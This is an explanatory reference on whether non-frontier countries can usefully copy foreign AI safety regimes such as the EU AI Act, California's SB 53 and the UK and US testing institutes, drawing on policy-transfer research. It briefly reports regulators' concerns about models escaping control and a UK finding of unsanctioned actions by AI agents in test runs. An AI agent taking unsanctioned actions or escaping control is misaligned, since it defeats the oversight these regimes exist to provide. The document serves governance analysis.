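# When copying another country's AI safety regime works for a non-frontier nation

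## What is a country copying when it copies an AI safety regime?

An AI safety regime is the set of laws, public bodies and working arrangements a state uses to try to keep the most capable AI models from causing serious harm. The first ones took shape between 2023 and 2025 in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and other countries have since drawn on them. Political scientists call this policy transfer, meaning the use of one country's policies, institutions or laws in making another's. The country where a rule began is the origin country, and the country that adopts it is the borrower. In most borrowers, citizens and firms use frontier AI models every day, but none of the companies that build those models has its headquarters there.

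### Frontier models and the countries without them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators often use a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets this threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Computation is a rough proxy for capability because a company that learns to train more efficiently can build a stronger model with less of it. California's Department of Technology must advise by January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the definition still fits the models at the frontier.

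*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to sort countries. It counts a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above the Californian threshold by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates of training compute. It calls such jurisdictions "AI middle powers" if they also have some influence as markets, as regional rule-makers or in international negotiations. "Non-frontier nation" is a slightly wider term for any country where no frontier developer has its headquarters. Neither term depends on wealth, and the twenty jurisdictions in the study include Japan, Germany and Switzerland as well as Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. None of them can regulate a frontier model at the point where its developer sets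 its capabilities.

France and Canada are close to the line between frontier and non-frontier countries. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below 10^26 operations of compute. The two countries' place in the sample therefore depends on those estimates, and one large training run could change it. Whether a copied rule would apply to a domestic company also depends on which models the rule covers. In France, a duty on general-purpose models of every size would apply to Mistral, which has offices and staff under French law, but a duty on frontier models alone would apply to no French company.

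The United Kingdom is a stranger case. Google DeepMind, a leading frontier laboratory, has its headquarters in London, and the British government set up the first AI safety institute. Schwab and colleagues nonetheless count the country among the twenty. That fits their test if the developer is taken to be Google, DeepMind's Californian parent. One could reasonably disagree, since much of the laboratory's expertise is in London. British ministers, though, talk as if the country receives frontier AI from abroad. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Reynolds pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China and warned that if Britain made rules alone, it could restrict access to technology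 from overseas.

The European Union hosts no frontier developer by this test either. So two of the four regimes that other countries usually copy come from places that already had to deal with models built elsewhere.

### A regime comes in parts

A country usually copies separate instruments, such as a compute threshold, a testing duty, an institute or a reporting rule, rather than a whole regime. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks from US states, the EU, an international summit and the developer Anthropic. All nine include a written safety framework, some publication of it, an assessment of the model's risks and measures to reduce them. Beyond that, they differ. New York's RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, while the Californian and European deadlines depend on severity. Illinois requires evaluation by an outside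 party, but California dropped that requirement from its bill before it passed.

Countries can also change the parts they copy. The EU and South Korea both use a compute threshold, but South Korea's is ten times higher, and a model there must also meet conditions on how advanced it is and how severe its risks are before the duties apply. A model trained with an amount of compute between the two thresholds therefore carries extra duties in the EU but not the corresponding ones in South Korea.

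Each part also depends on something outside itself, such as a prosecutor with jurisdiction over the company, a laboratory with cleared staff, or a developer that responds when contacted. These are supporting institutions, the bodies, powers and relationships that an instrument relies on in its origin country. The law names some of them, but a drafter working from the text alone could miss the many it doesn't name.

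### The four usual originals

**The EU AI Act**, adopted in 2024, is hard law, meaning it binds companies whether or not they agree to it. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, which develops a model and puts it on the market, rather than the deployer, which uses the model in its own work. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document certain information and supply it to authorities or to companies building on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also address large-scale dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, but a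 provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate smaller models.

A Code of Practice sets out the details for providers, including a safety and security framework, a report on each model and a staged timetable for reporting serious incidents. The Code is not binding by itself, and companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's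 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Act also has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which are easy to confuse with its rules for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission's proposal to delay the high-risk rules did not directly affect its powers over general-purpose models. A country that copies "the AI Act" may therefore be copying rules about uses, rules about models, or both.

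**California's SB 53.** SB 53 regulates mainly through disclosure. It applies to frontier developers, with heavier duties for "large" ones, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a mass-casualty weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the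 risks from using its models internally.

All frontier developers, whatever their size, must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. They may not retaliate against employees responsible for handling safety risks who report serious dangers.

No state laboratory tests the models, and no developer needs permission to release one. A large developer must describe its approach to outside evaluators and disclose how far it involved them, but it need not hire any. The statute has force because a large developer can break the law by violating its own published framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer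 must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it does not.

**The UK AI Security Institute.** An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to punish. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces this kind of body to a British taskforce of April 2023, which became the AI Safety Institute that November with around £100 million in funding. It has since been renamed the AI Security Institute. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government argued that the institute was needed because companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and because only governments had the very sensitive knowledge required for tests touching on national security. The institute evaluates models before release, develops testing methods and works with its counterparts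 abroad. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have set up similar bodies.

Developers have no legal duty to the institute, which cannot compel them to hand over a model and depends on their goodwill. A bad test result doesn't trigger a penalty either. When the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, it was able to publish its findings and did so. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, complained that same month that the testing was disconnected from regulatory action. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August without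 ruling out a law. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists powers of access to models, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous system among the things Britain lacks. Reynolds's answer in December leaves the institute unchanged for now.

**Voluntary testing in the United States.** The federal government also tests models by agreement with their developers, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. By June 2026, CSIS reports, CAISI had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The White House considered a stronger process that spring, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities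 by itself. The executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. Companies can legally decline to take part, and Congress has passed no frontier AI statute to back the arrangement.

However, the federal government has used other powers over these companies. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

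### What changes when the developer is abroad

Suppose another country's parliament enacted SB 53 word for word. The definitions would still work. So would the duty to publish a safety framework, though the country would gain little from it, since anyone can already read the document that the developer publishes for California. The incident rule would be less reliable, because a developer usually discovers an incident inside its own systems and the country's emergency office would have no independent way of knowing that one had occurred. The whistleblower clause would cover employees who mostly work abroad under a different employment law. The country's attorney general would have to win any penalty from a company whose managers and assets might all be overseas.

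A frontier developer trains its model, tests it and decides that it is safe enough to release, all under another state's jurisdiction. It can change the model later, and the change may reach users in the copying country the same day. Schwab and colleagues use sexual imagery of children to show why the early stages matter. Whether a model can produce such images depends on its training data and safety tuning, but someone may produce them wherever the model is available. A non-frontier nation, in their words, must govern models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". It can more easily regulate the deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms at the other end of the supply chain.

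None of the four regimes requires a developer to obtain a licence before training, but a country that copies one probably still loses the threat of government action behind it. A company deciding whether to let CAISI test its model is dealing with a government that has recently considered compulsory review and has cut off foreign users by directive. A country that sets up a voluntary testing scheme of the same design has no comparable power in reserve. The British institute is the best evidence against this argument, because it obtained early access to leading models without any legal power. But it had money, scarce expertise and a head start, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri still describe its access as under threat.

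The EU has tried to use the size of its market to make up for the missing developers. Its duties apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the model was trained, and the maximum fine grows with the company's worldwide turnover. A smaller country can easily copy both clauses, but it then has to ask whether the developer would comply or withhold the model. Reynolds asked the same question about Britain, which is itself a fairly large market.

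## What does research on policy transfer say about when borrowing works?

Reynolds's worry that a foreign developer might stay away rather than comply is specific to rules about technology from abroad. Many of the other things that can go wrong with a borrowed rule were familiar before AI regulation, because governments have long copied each other's laws. Scholars who study how those copies fared have produced a useful vocabulary and a long dispute among lawyers, but less data than one would like.

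### Degrees of copying and routes to failure

Much of the vocabulary of policy transfer research comes from two articles by the political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh, *Who Learns What from Whom* (1996) and *Learning from Abroad* (2000). Benson and Jordan (2011) credit the first with turning scattered work on the topic into a distinct research subject.

Dolowitz and Marsh distinguish four degrees of policy transfer. A country copies when it adopts a policy whole, as a parliament would by enacting the text of SB 53. It emulates when it adopts the idea behind a policy but not the details, for example by taking from SB 53 the idea that developers should disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and then writing its own statute. It makes a combination when it mixes policies from several places, such as the EU's compute threshold and a British-style institute. Inspiration is the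 loosest degree, where a foreign policy prompts a change at home but the result doesn't draw on the original.

They also name three ways transfer can fail. In an uninformed transfer, the borrower knows too little about how the policy works in its origin country. An incomplete transfer leaves out something that made the policy succeed there. An inappropriate transfer ignores differences between the two countries' economies, politics or aims. They find all three faults in Britain's Child Support Agency of 1993, which drew on American schemes for making absent parents pay maintenance. Stone (2003) uses the same three categories and mentions that anthropologists have sometimes called such cases "maladaption".

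All three mistakes are easy to make with SB 53. A drafter who assumes that its fines cover every frontier developer is uninformed, because they apply only to large ones. Copying the duty to follow a safety framework without the protection for employees who report dangers would be incomplete, because those reports are one of the few ways an outsider might learn of a breach. The $500 million revenue test would be inappropriate in a country whose main problem was small firms adapting freely available models.

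Richard Rose, another political scientist, set out a procedure for borrowing in *What Is Lesson-Drawing?* (1991). He defines a lesson as a conclusion about a programme elsewhere that a government can act on, and it may well be a warning. The policymaker searches for a programme, models how it works where it is, designs a version for home, and, before adopting it, estimates whether that version would work. The model has to show who does what, with which staff, money and powers, so reading the law is not enough to build it. Rose later listed conditions that make a programme easier to move, including a simple link between cause and effect, a small change for the borrower, similar resources, and institutions that can substitute for the original ones. A borrower of SB 53 could meet the last condition without copying California's Office of Emergency Services, as long as it has an office that can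 receive a report at night and staff who know whom to call.

Lodge and James (2003), in *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, doubt that these ideas explain much. They ask whether lesson-drawing differs from ordinary policymaking, and they object that Dolowitz and Marsh relabel failure as a type of transfer without giving an independent reason for it. The objection is fair. If an analyst looks for a missing part only after a policy fails, calling the result an "incomplete transfer" doesn't explain the failure. The term is useful only when someone can say before adoption which parts an instrument needs.

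### Does a rule survive the journey?

Comparative lawyers call a borrowed rule a legal transplant, and they have argued for decades about whether one is possible. Alan Watson, the legal historian who made the term popular, thought that rules move easily. He cited rules on married couples' property that passed from the Visigoths to Spain, then to California, and from there to other western states. Because so many rules have been used in so many societies, Watson concluded that law has no close tie to the society that uses it, and that a single basic code of private law for the whole Western world would be fairly easy to draft. A former member of the Scottish Law Commission had described how English and Scottish drafters, trying to unify contract law, found that they thought in opposed ways. Watson found this too academic, because he thought different rules irritate practising lawyers and businesspeople,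 who rarely notice different habits of thought.

Pierre Legrand, in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997), argued that nobody has ever transplanted a rule. For Legrand, a rule is both its words and the meaning a community of interpreters gives them, and much of that meaning comes from the interpreters' education, language and legal tradition. When another country copies the words, its lawyers give them a different meaning. Legrand doesn't deny that legal ideas migrate, only that they "take root in their new environment without having been modified in any way".

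Watson replied that he had always accepted this. If a gardener sells a tomato seedling, it may flourish or wither in the buyer's soil, but someone has still moved a plant. The same law can work differently even within one country, as a ban on cocaine does for a street dealer and a police officer. Watson also thought that a shared text may bring legal thinking in different countries closer together over time. The two men agree on more than their titles suggest. Both expect countries to copy a law's wording and its effects to vary, but they disagree about how much the wording is worth by itself.

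For AI rules, the answer probably differs from clause to clause. A threshold of 10^26 operations or a deadline of 15 days means the same in Kenya as in California. Legrand's argument applies more strongly to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which depends on whether a risk is "foreseeable" and "material". A judge elsewhere would read those words in light of that country's own negligence law, and might reach a different result from a Californian court without being wrong.

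### A test on forty-nine countries

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, tried to measure what the lawyers were arguing about by classifying 49 countries according to how each first acquired a comprehensive formal legal system, mostly in the nineteenth century. Ten were "origins", such as France, England and the United States, whose law developed largely at home. The other 39 received theirs from outside. Eleven of these counted as "receptive", either because they adapted the foreign law to local conditions or because their people already knew its basic principles. The remaining 28 counted as "unreceptive".

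Adaptation in this sense need not mean many changes, because the classification depends on whether somebody made an informed choice. Japan counts as receptive because its reformers studied several foreign systems, moved from French to German models and left room for local custom. Colombia counts as unreceptive because its legislators adopted a Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly and removed a requirement for state approval of new corporations, apparently without considering the effects. When they amended the code at the end of the century, they made approval compulsory, although most other countries had by then relaxed the rule.

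The outcome is an index of "legality", which measures how effective legal institutions are in practice. It combines survey ratings from 1980 to 1995 for the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, and low risks of expropriation and broken contracts. Scores in the sample range from 8.5 to 21.9, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The regression includes the type of transplant and controls for the family of law a country received and for membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

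| Characteristic of the country | Estimated difference in legality | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unreceptive transplant | −3.02 | 0.96 |
| French legal family | −2.06 | 0.68 |
| OECD member | +4.27 | 0.93 |

An unreceptive transplant scores about 0.7 standard deviations lower than an otherwise similar country. Receptive transplants do no worse than the countries where the laws originated. Legal families alone cannot explain the pattern. The paper also estimates that unreceptive transplants have lower incomes, entirely because their legal institutions are weaker. By its calculation, Colombia's income per head in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400 if it had received its law the way Japan did.

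The finding holds up well under different country classifications and governance ratings. Treating Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive makes the estimated gap slightly larger, and reclassifying the United States, Finland and Norway as receptive transplants leaves it unchanged. With a different set of governance ratings for 1997 and 1998, the gap is 87 percent of a standard deviation.

A regression across countries still cannot show that careful reception of foreign law caused better institutions. Rodrik (2012), in *Why We Learn Nothing from Regressing Economic Growth on Policies*, argues that when governments choose policies in response to their circumstances, we can learn nothing about whether a policy works from its correlation with performance. A related problem here is that the conditions that made careful reception possible may also have improved institutions. Japan could adapt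 German law partly because its state could commission years of comparative research, and that state might have built good courts with almost any code. In Australia and Canada, the settlers who knew English law also brought administrators and money.

The influence of a country's receptivity is also hard to separate from that of OECD membership. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, and only three of the other 21 did not, so the estimates depend on those seven countries to distinguish the two. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that a bad start with foreign law may have kept countries out of the OECD. If so, membership is partly a result of what they were trying to measure.

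The classification also doesn't predict how a country will handle one new statute. It describes how a whole legal system arrived several generations ago, often by force. South Korea is "unreceptive" because Japan imposed its codes there as a colonial power, and Singapore is "unreceptive" too, though few people would now call either state bad at regulation. For a legislator in 2026, the study's most useful result is that the way a country adopted foreign law predicted its enforcement better than the choice of model did. This gives governments some reason to reconsider spending most of their effort on choosing between EU and California law.

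### Why governments copy when it does not help

Research on how policies spread may help explain why careless borrowing is popular despite its poor results. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) studies diffusion, in which earlier choices in some countries systematically influence later choices in others. Between 1980 and 2000, the share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30 percent to almost 60 percent. Privatisation and the opening of financial markets followed the same pattern, spreading slowly, then fast, then slowly again. The paper describes four mechanisms that could produce this pattern: learning, competition, coercion and emulation.

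Learning is the most defensible reason to borrow a policy. A government watches what happened elsewhere and adopts what worked. In the conclusion to a later book on the subject, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons find that learning as economics textbooks describe it demands more information and better inference than governments can manage. AI regulation is an extreme case because there has been little to observe. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026. A country that had copied either law by late 2026 could have learned from its drafting and the arguments about it, but hardly from its results.

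The same authors find strong support for the idea that competition leads governments to copy rivals so as not to lose business, at least where investors can see a direct link between a policy and their returns, as with taxes. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) describes this as a race to attract investment and sell exports by making business cheaper. In AI, competition could lead a country to match the rules of a large market its firms want to enter, or to drop a requirement that its neighbours have not imposed.

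A powerful state can coerce others without threatening force, by attaching conditions to loans or trade, working through an international organisation, or exploiting a monopoly on expertise. A minister who favours an unpopular rule may welcome this pressure. Simmons and colleagues cite the political scientist James Vreeland, who argues that governments often accept loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) because they want someone else to impose the conditions.

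Emulation in this literature means imitation for the sake of legitimacy, unlike in Dolowitz and Marsh's usage. Experts and international bodies define what a modern state should have, and governments adopt it. According to E-International Relations' *Diffusion Across International Organizations*, an organisation that copies its peers may gain legitimacy, resources and better prospects of survival. A government that announces an AI safety institute can gain a seat at international meetings before the institute has done any testing.

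Aydin, in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad*, notes that researchers often struggle to tell these motives apart in a real case. A borrower usually doesn't need to know the motive, since a rule can work even if it was adopted under pressure, or go unused even if it was admired. Motive matters most after adoption. When a government copies a law to impress people abroad who look only at the text of its laws, nobody rewards the officials who enforce it.

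### Rules for others to see

In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for a state adopting the outward forms of institutions that work elsewhere, which hides the fact that its own do not work. Berkowitz and colleagues, citing the historian William Kirby, describe a similar gap between form and function in early-twentieth-century China, where many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses.

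Pritchett and colleagues argue that mimicry persists because donors reward an organisation for adopting best practice on paper, whether or not its performance improves, so its managers have little reason to attempt the harder work of improving it. They call this a capability trap. It gets worse with what they call premature load bearing, when reformers give a new body tasks that are too complex for it, too early. The body fails in public and loses the support it needed to improve. Pritchett and colleagues accept some borrowing, because vaccines work everywhere and there are only so many ways to stop hyperinflation, but they see problems when the work requires officials to exercise judgement case by case.

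The examples of weak states in this research include Haiti and Liberia, and Germany and Japan clearly don't belong in that group. But a state can be capable at some tasks and not at others. One with an excellent tax office may employ nobody who can tell whether an AI developer properly tested its model for dangerous biological knowledge.

Banking is a well-documented case. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, sets standards for the capital that banks must hold against losses. The standards are not legally binding and were designed for large international banks, but many poorer countries outside the committee adopted them. *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), edited by Emily Jones, examines why in eleven case studies from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Politicians hoped to attract foreign investors, regulators cared about their standing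 among foreign colleagues, and local banks wanted to reassure supervisors in countries where they planned to open branches. The IMF and the World Bank often encouraged adoption.

Basel II, the 2004 version of the rules, shows how badly they could fit. It was meant to tie a bank's capital more closely to the riskiness of its loans. Under the standard method, how much a loan to a company counts depends on the company's credit rating, and a loan to an unrated company generally counts in full, as company loans already did under the 1988 rules. Where hardly any company has a rating, a supervisor can adopt the whole text and leave the capital behind company loans almost unchanged. The rule needed a rating industry to work, and that was never part of the transfer. Basel II also lets banks calculate risk with their own models, but then the supervisor needs specialists who can tell when a model understates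 a bank's risk.

The book's chapter on Angola takes its title from a Portuguese expression for laws passed to satisfy foreigners, "for the English to see". It describes how banking rules moved towards international standards while enforcement lagged, in a sector where many owners had political connections. Ethiopia, which kept foreign banks out and directed much of its credit through the state, had little use for the newer standards and largely ignored them. Several regulators adopted only parts of the standards. Copying was sometimes useful, because a bank that wants to open a branch abroad benefits if its home regulator looks credible.

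All these regulators licensed the banks they regulated and could send inspectors to the head office, an advantage that a non-frontier nation lacks with AI.

### Five questions for a borrowed instrument

None of these authors offers a test for AI rules. The five questions below are this reference's own, based on their work and on the problem of the absent developer. They are meant for use before a country adopts a rule, the stage at which Lodge and James found the older categories inadequate.

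1. Can the borrower reach the party that must obey? Older research on transfer could often take this for granted, since the banks, schools and courts it studied were inside the borrowing country.
2. Can it get the information the rule depends on? In the origin country, inspections, staff who speak up and ordinary contact with the company may supply facts that the statute never mentions.
3. Can it judge that information? Basel supervisors could demand a bank's risk model and still have nobody able to check it.
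4. Does anything follow a breach? The consequence may be a fine, a lost contract or public embarrassment, but someone must have both the power and a reason to impose it.
5. Does the rule's trigger fit the harm the borrower faces? The trigger is whatever brings a company or an event under the rule, such as a compute threshold or a number of deaths. Basel II's use of credit ratings was a poor fit where companies had none.

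A borrower should ask the questions about each instrument separately, and sometimes about each half of an instrument. Suppose a country of ten million people copies SB 53's central duty, so that any large frontier developer offering a model there must publish a safety framework and follow it.

The country's ability to compel foreign developers hardly matters at first, because they already publish these documents for California. The copied clause would make a difference only if a developer stopped publishing, perhaps because California had repealed its law. The country would then have to make a foreign company do something its home state no longer required.

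Anyone can see whether a company has a framework, but checking whether the company followed it requires knowledge of internal test results, meetings and decisions, most of them in another country. A borrower that copied only the framework clause would lack California's risk summaries and whistleblower protection. Even if it copied all three, it would still depend on the company to send the summaries.

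Judging the document is the easiest part, since a few well-chosen specialists could read the frameworks, compare them and point out promises too vague to break. This is much cheaper than testing models, and readers elsewhere could use the results. Judging compliance is harder because it requires internal evidence that the country cannot easily obtain.

Even in California, the maximum fine for each violation is small compared with a large developer's revenue, though a lawsuit by the state's Attorney General would bring the developer unwelcome attention at home. A small country would struggle to collect a fine at all. Publishing a finding that a developer had broken its commitments might have more effect there, provided that customers or other regulators acted on it.

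The copied trigger covers some of the borrower's dangers quite well, such as a mass-casualty weapon built with a frontier model's help, which could kill people in any country. It would probably not cover a wave of fraud in the national language, or harm from a smaller model that a local firm had adapted. The drafter can change the threshold more easily than anything else on the list, because it is only a number. But a lower threshold would bring in companies that have never written a framework for California, and the country would then have to get them to comply on its own.

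## Can a country without frontier developers bind a developer abroad?

A developer with no office in a country can obey its rules, ignore them or stop serving the country. Most thinking about this choice starts from the Brussels effect, law professor Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. The effect is de facto when a company follows the EU rule everywhere because one worldwide practice is easier to run than two, and de jure when other governments write similar rules into their own laws. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the most celebrated digital example. Companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

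### Bradford's conditions in a small market

Bradford expects the de facto Brussels effect where a market is large, its regulator is capable, its rules are strict, what it regulates cannot easily move elsewhere, and companies cannot cheaply split their products or practices by market. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied these conditions to the EU's AI law while it was still a proposal and found them fairly favourable. They are much less favourable for a country of ten million people.

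A small market gives a country little leverage over a foreign developer. The EU has about 450 million consumers, which is usually reason enough to build a compliant product, while a small country's users may bring in less revenue than compliance costs. Limited regulatory capacity is also a problem. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that customers may treat EU compliance as a sign that a product is trustworthy, which gives a company a reason to offer the compliant version elsewhere. A small regulator's approval adds little for a company that already has EU approval.

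Strictness is important in Bradford's account because a lax rule would change nothing abroad. A country that copies a rule usually wants compliance only at home, so its rule need not be strict, and the country may be better off if the rule requires nothing new of developers.

The remaining two conditions are less straightforward. A manufacturer can move a factory to escape a labour law, but a developer cannot move a country's users. This is as true of a small country as of the EU, but the developer loses far less by giving up the small country's users. The harder a product is to split by market, the further a large market's rules spread and the less likely a developer is to accept a new demand from a small one. If a small country demands a change that a developer can make only by retraining its model, the developer would have to alter its product worldwide to keep a small fraction of its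 customers, and would probably leave instead. If the EU demands the same change, the developer has good reason to make it, and then little reason to keep the old version for anyone else.

### Can a developer comply in one market only?

The researcher Joel Christoph thinks AI companies can often split their compliance by market, according to Schwab and colleagues' summary of his April 2026 article, *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*. To meet the GDPR, firms rebuilt the systems that store data and record consent, and they then had no economic reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. An AI company, however, can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the documents around it. It can give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. The second set of documents costs little because the company has already paid for the model.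 Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where EU rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. He thinks those rules could shape practice only if the EU specifies them early enough.

M. V. Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, expected the opposite from the EU's Code of Practice. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures apply to models throughout, not to the products built on them. Customising a model for each market is expensive, the argument goes, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for its signatories.

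Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than this suggests, because the case Christoph treats as an exception is the one Iradukunda writes about. The answer also depends on which of the Code's measures is involved. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering the training data and releasing a model in stages among the ways a signatory can reduce an unacceptable risk. Under the Code, signatories should also protect the model from theft. The right-hand column below is an inference from how companies train and release models.

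| Measure | Can a developer confine it to one market? |
|---|---|
| Safety framework and model report | Yes, by sending them only where the law requires |
| Staged release | Yes, by releasing later or to fewer users there |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes, by using the customer's location |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, but it must then maintain two versions |
| Filtering the training data | Only by training a second model |
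| Protecting the model from theft | No, because a thief can use a stolen copy anywhere |

Developers have already used staged release in this way. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, two months after opening it in 180 other countries and territories, because the Irish privacy regulator had asked for more information first.

A non-frontier nation gets the measures at the bottom of the table without passing a law. If a developer filters dangerous biology out of its training data to satisfy the EU, users in Nairobi get the filtered model too. The nation has to ask for the documents at the top, but these are the cheapest for a developer to supply. *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team deciding whether to write its first model report for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators can use. Christoph wants the AI Office to require a standard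 summary of the model version tested and the evaluators' access and methods. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation was good enough without commissioning another. He expects this to appeal most to countries that import AI, since those hoping to build an industry may prefer their own system even if it costs more.

The Code may not become a baseline for every developer. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that companies can show they comply with the AI Act in other ways. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

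### What has become of the 2022 forecast?

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the EU's law. They thought the de facto effect was particularly likely for some "high-risk" products, such as medical devices and certain systems for managing workers. Nobody can check that prediction yet because the EU has postponed the main high-risk duties. They were more cautious about general-purpose models, but foresaw that legislators might add requirements for them, which legislators later did.

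Frontier developers now publish safety frameworks that cover their models worldwide, which is consistent with a de facto effect. The EU has probably made this practice harder to abandon, but it did not start it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published a framework before the EU's duties began in August 2025, and California now requires a similar document.

The de jure forecast has been less accurate. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds few countries copying the Act, with Peru the main exception. Crum had doubted that the Act would set a world standard because it is so procedural and leaves open much of what companies must do. He expected governments to try different rules, watch one another and copy selectively, with no central rule-maker.

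Siegmann and Anderljung also thought a "Washington effect" unlikely, since US law would probably not be stricter than the EU's. They were right about federal law. But a country can also influence others to weaken their rules, and CEPA's *The Washington Effect* examines whether the Trump administration's push for light regulation explains why Europe was considering a pause in its AI Act. According to CEPA, the new European Commission already wanted simpler rules and more competitive companies, so American pressure was at most part of the reason.

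### When does obeying pay?

In a simple model, a developer earns a profit R in a market and would pay c to comply with a rule there. If it ignores the rule, it suffers a sanction F with probability p, the chance that the regulator notices the breach, decides to act and manages to impose the penalty. The developer keeps R − c if it obeys, R − pF on average if it ignores the rule, and nothing if it leaves. It obeys when c is smaller than both the expected sanction, pF, and the profit it would lose by leaving, R.

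These numbers are invented. Let R be $60 million, F $20 million and p 0.3, so pF is $6 million. A bespoke rule, written for this country alone, costs $40 million to meet. A copy of a rule the developer already meets elsewhere costs $2 million, mostly for lawyers and local paperwork. In the last row, eight identical markets adopt the bespoke rule together, and the developer pays the $40 million only once.

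| Profit in $ million | Obey | Ignore | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke rule, one market | 20 | **54** | 0 |
| Copied rule, one market | **58** | 54 | 0 |
| Bespoke rule shared by eight markets | **440** | 432 | 0 |

The developer obeys the copied rule but ignores the bespoke one, even though the market would still be profitable after compliance. When eight countries share the bespoke rule, the expected sanctions total $48 million, enough to make compliance worthwhile.

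The shared rule works only by a small margin. With seven countries, the expected sanctions are $42 million and the developer still obeys, but with six they are $36 million and it doesn't. If each of the eight countries adds a local requirement costing a little over $1 million, compliance costs more than the expected sanctions and the developer ignores all eight countries' rules. So the countries would have to agree on the same text and then refrain from improving it. They would also have to enforce it separately, because a single joint fine of $20 million would deter no more than one country's fine does.

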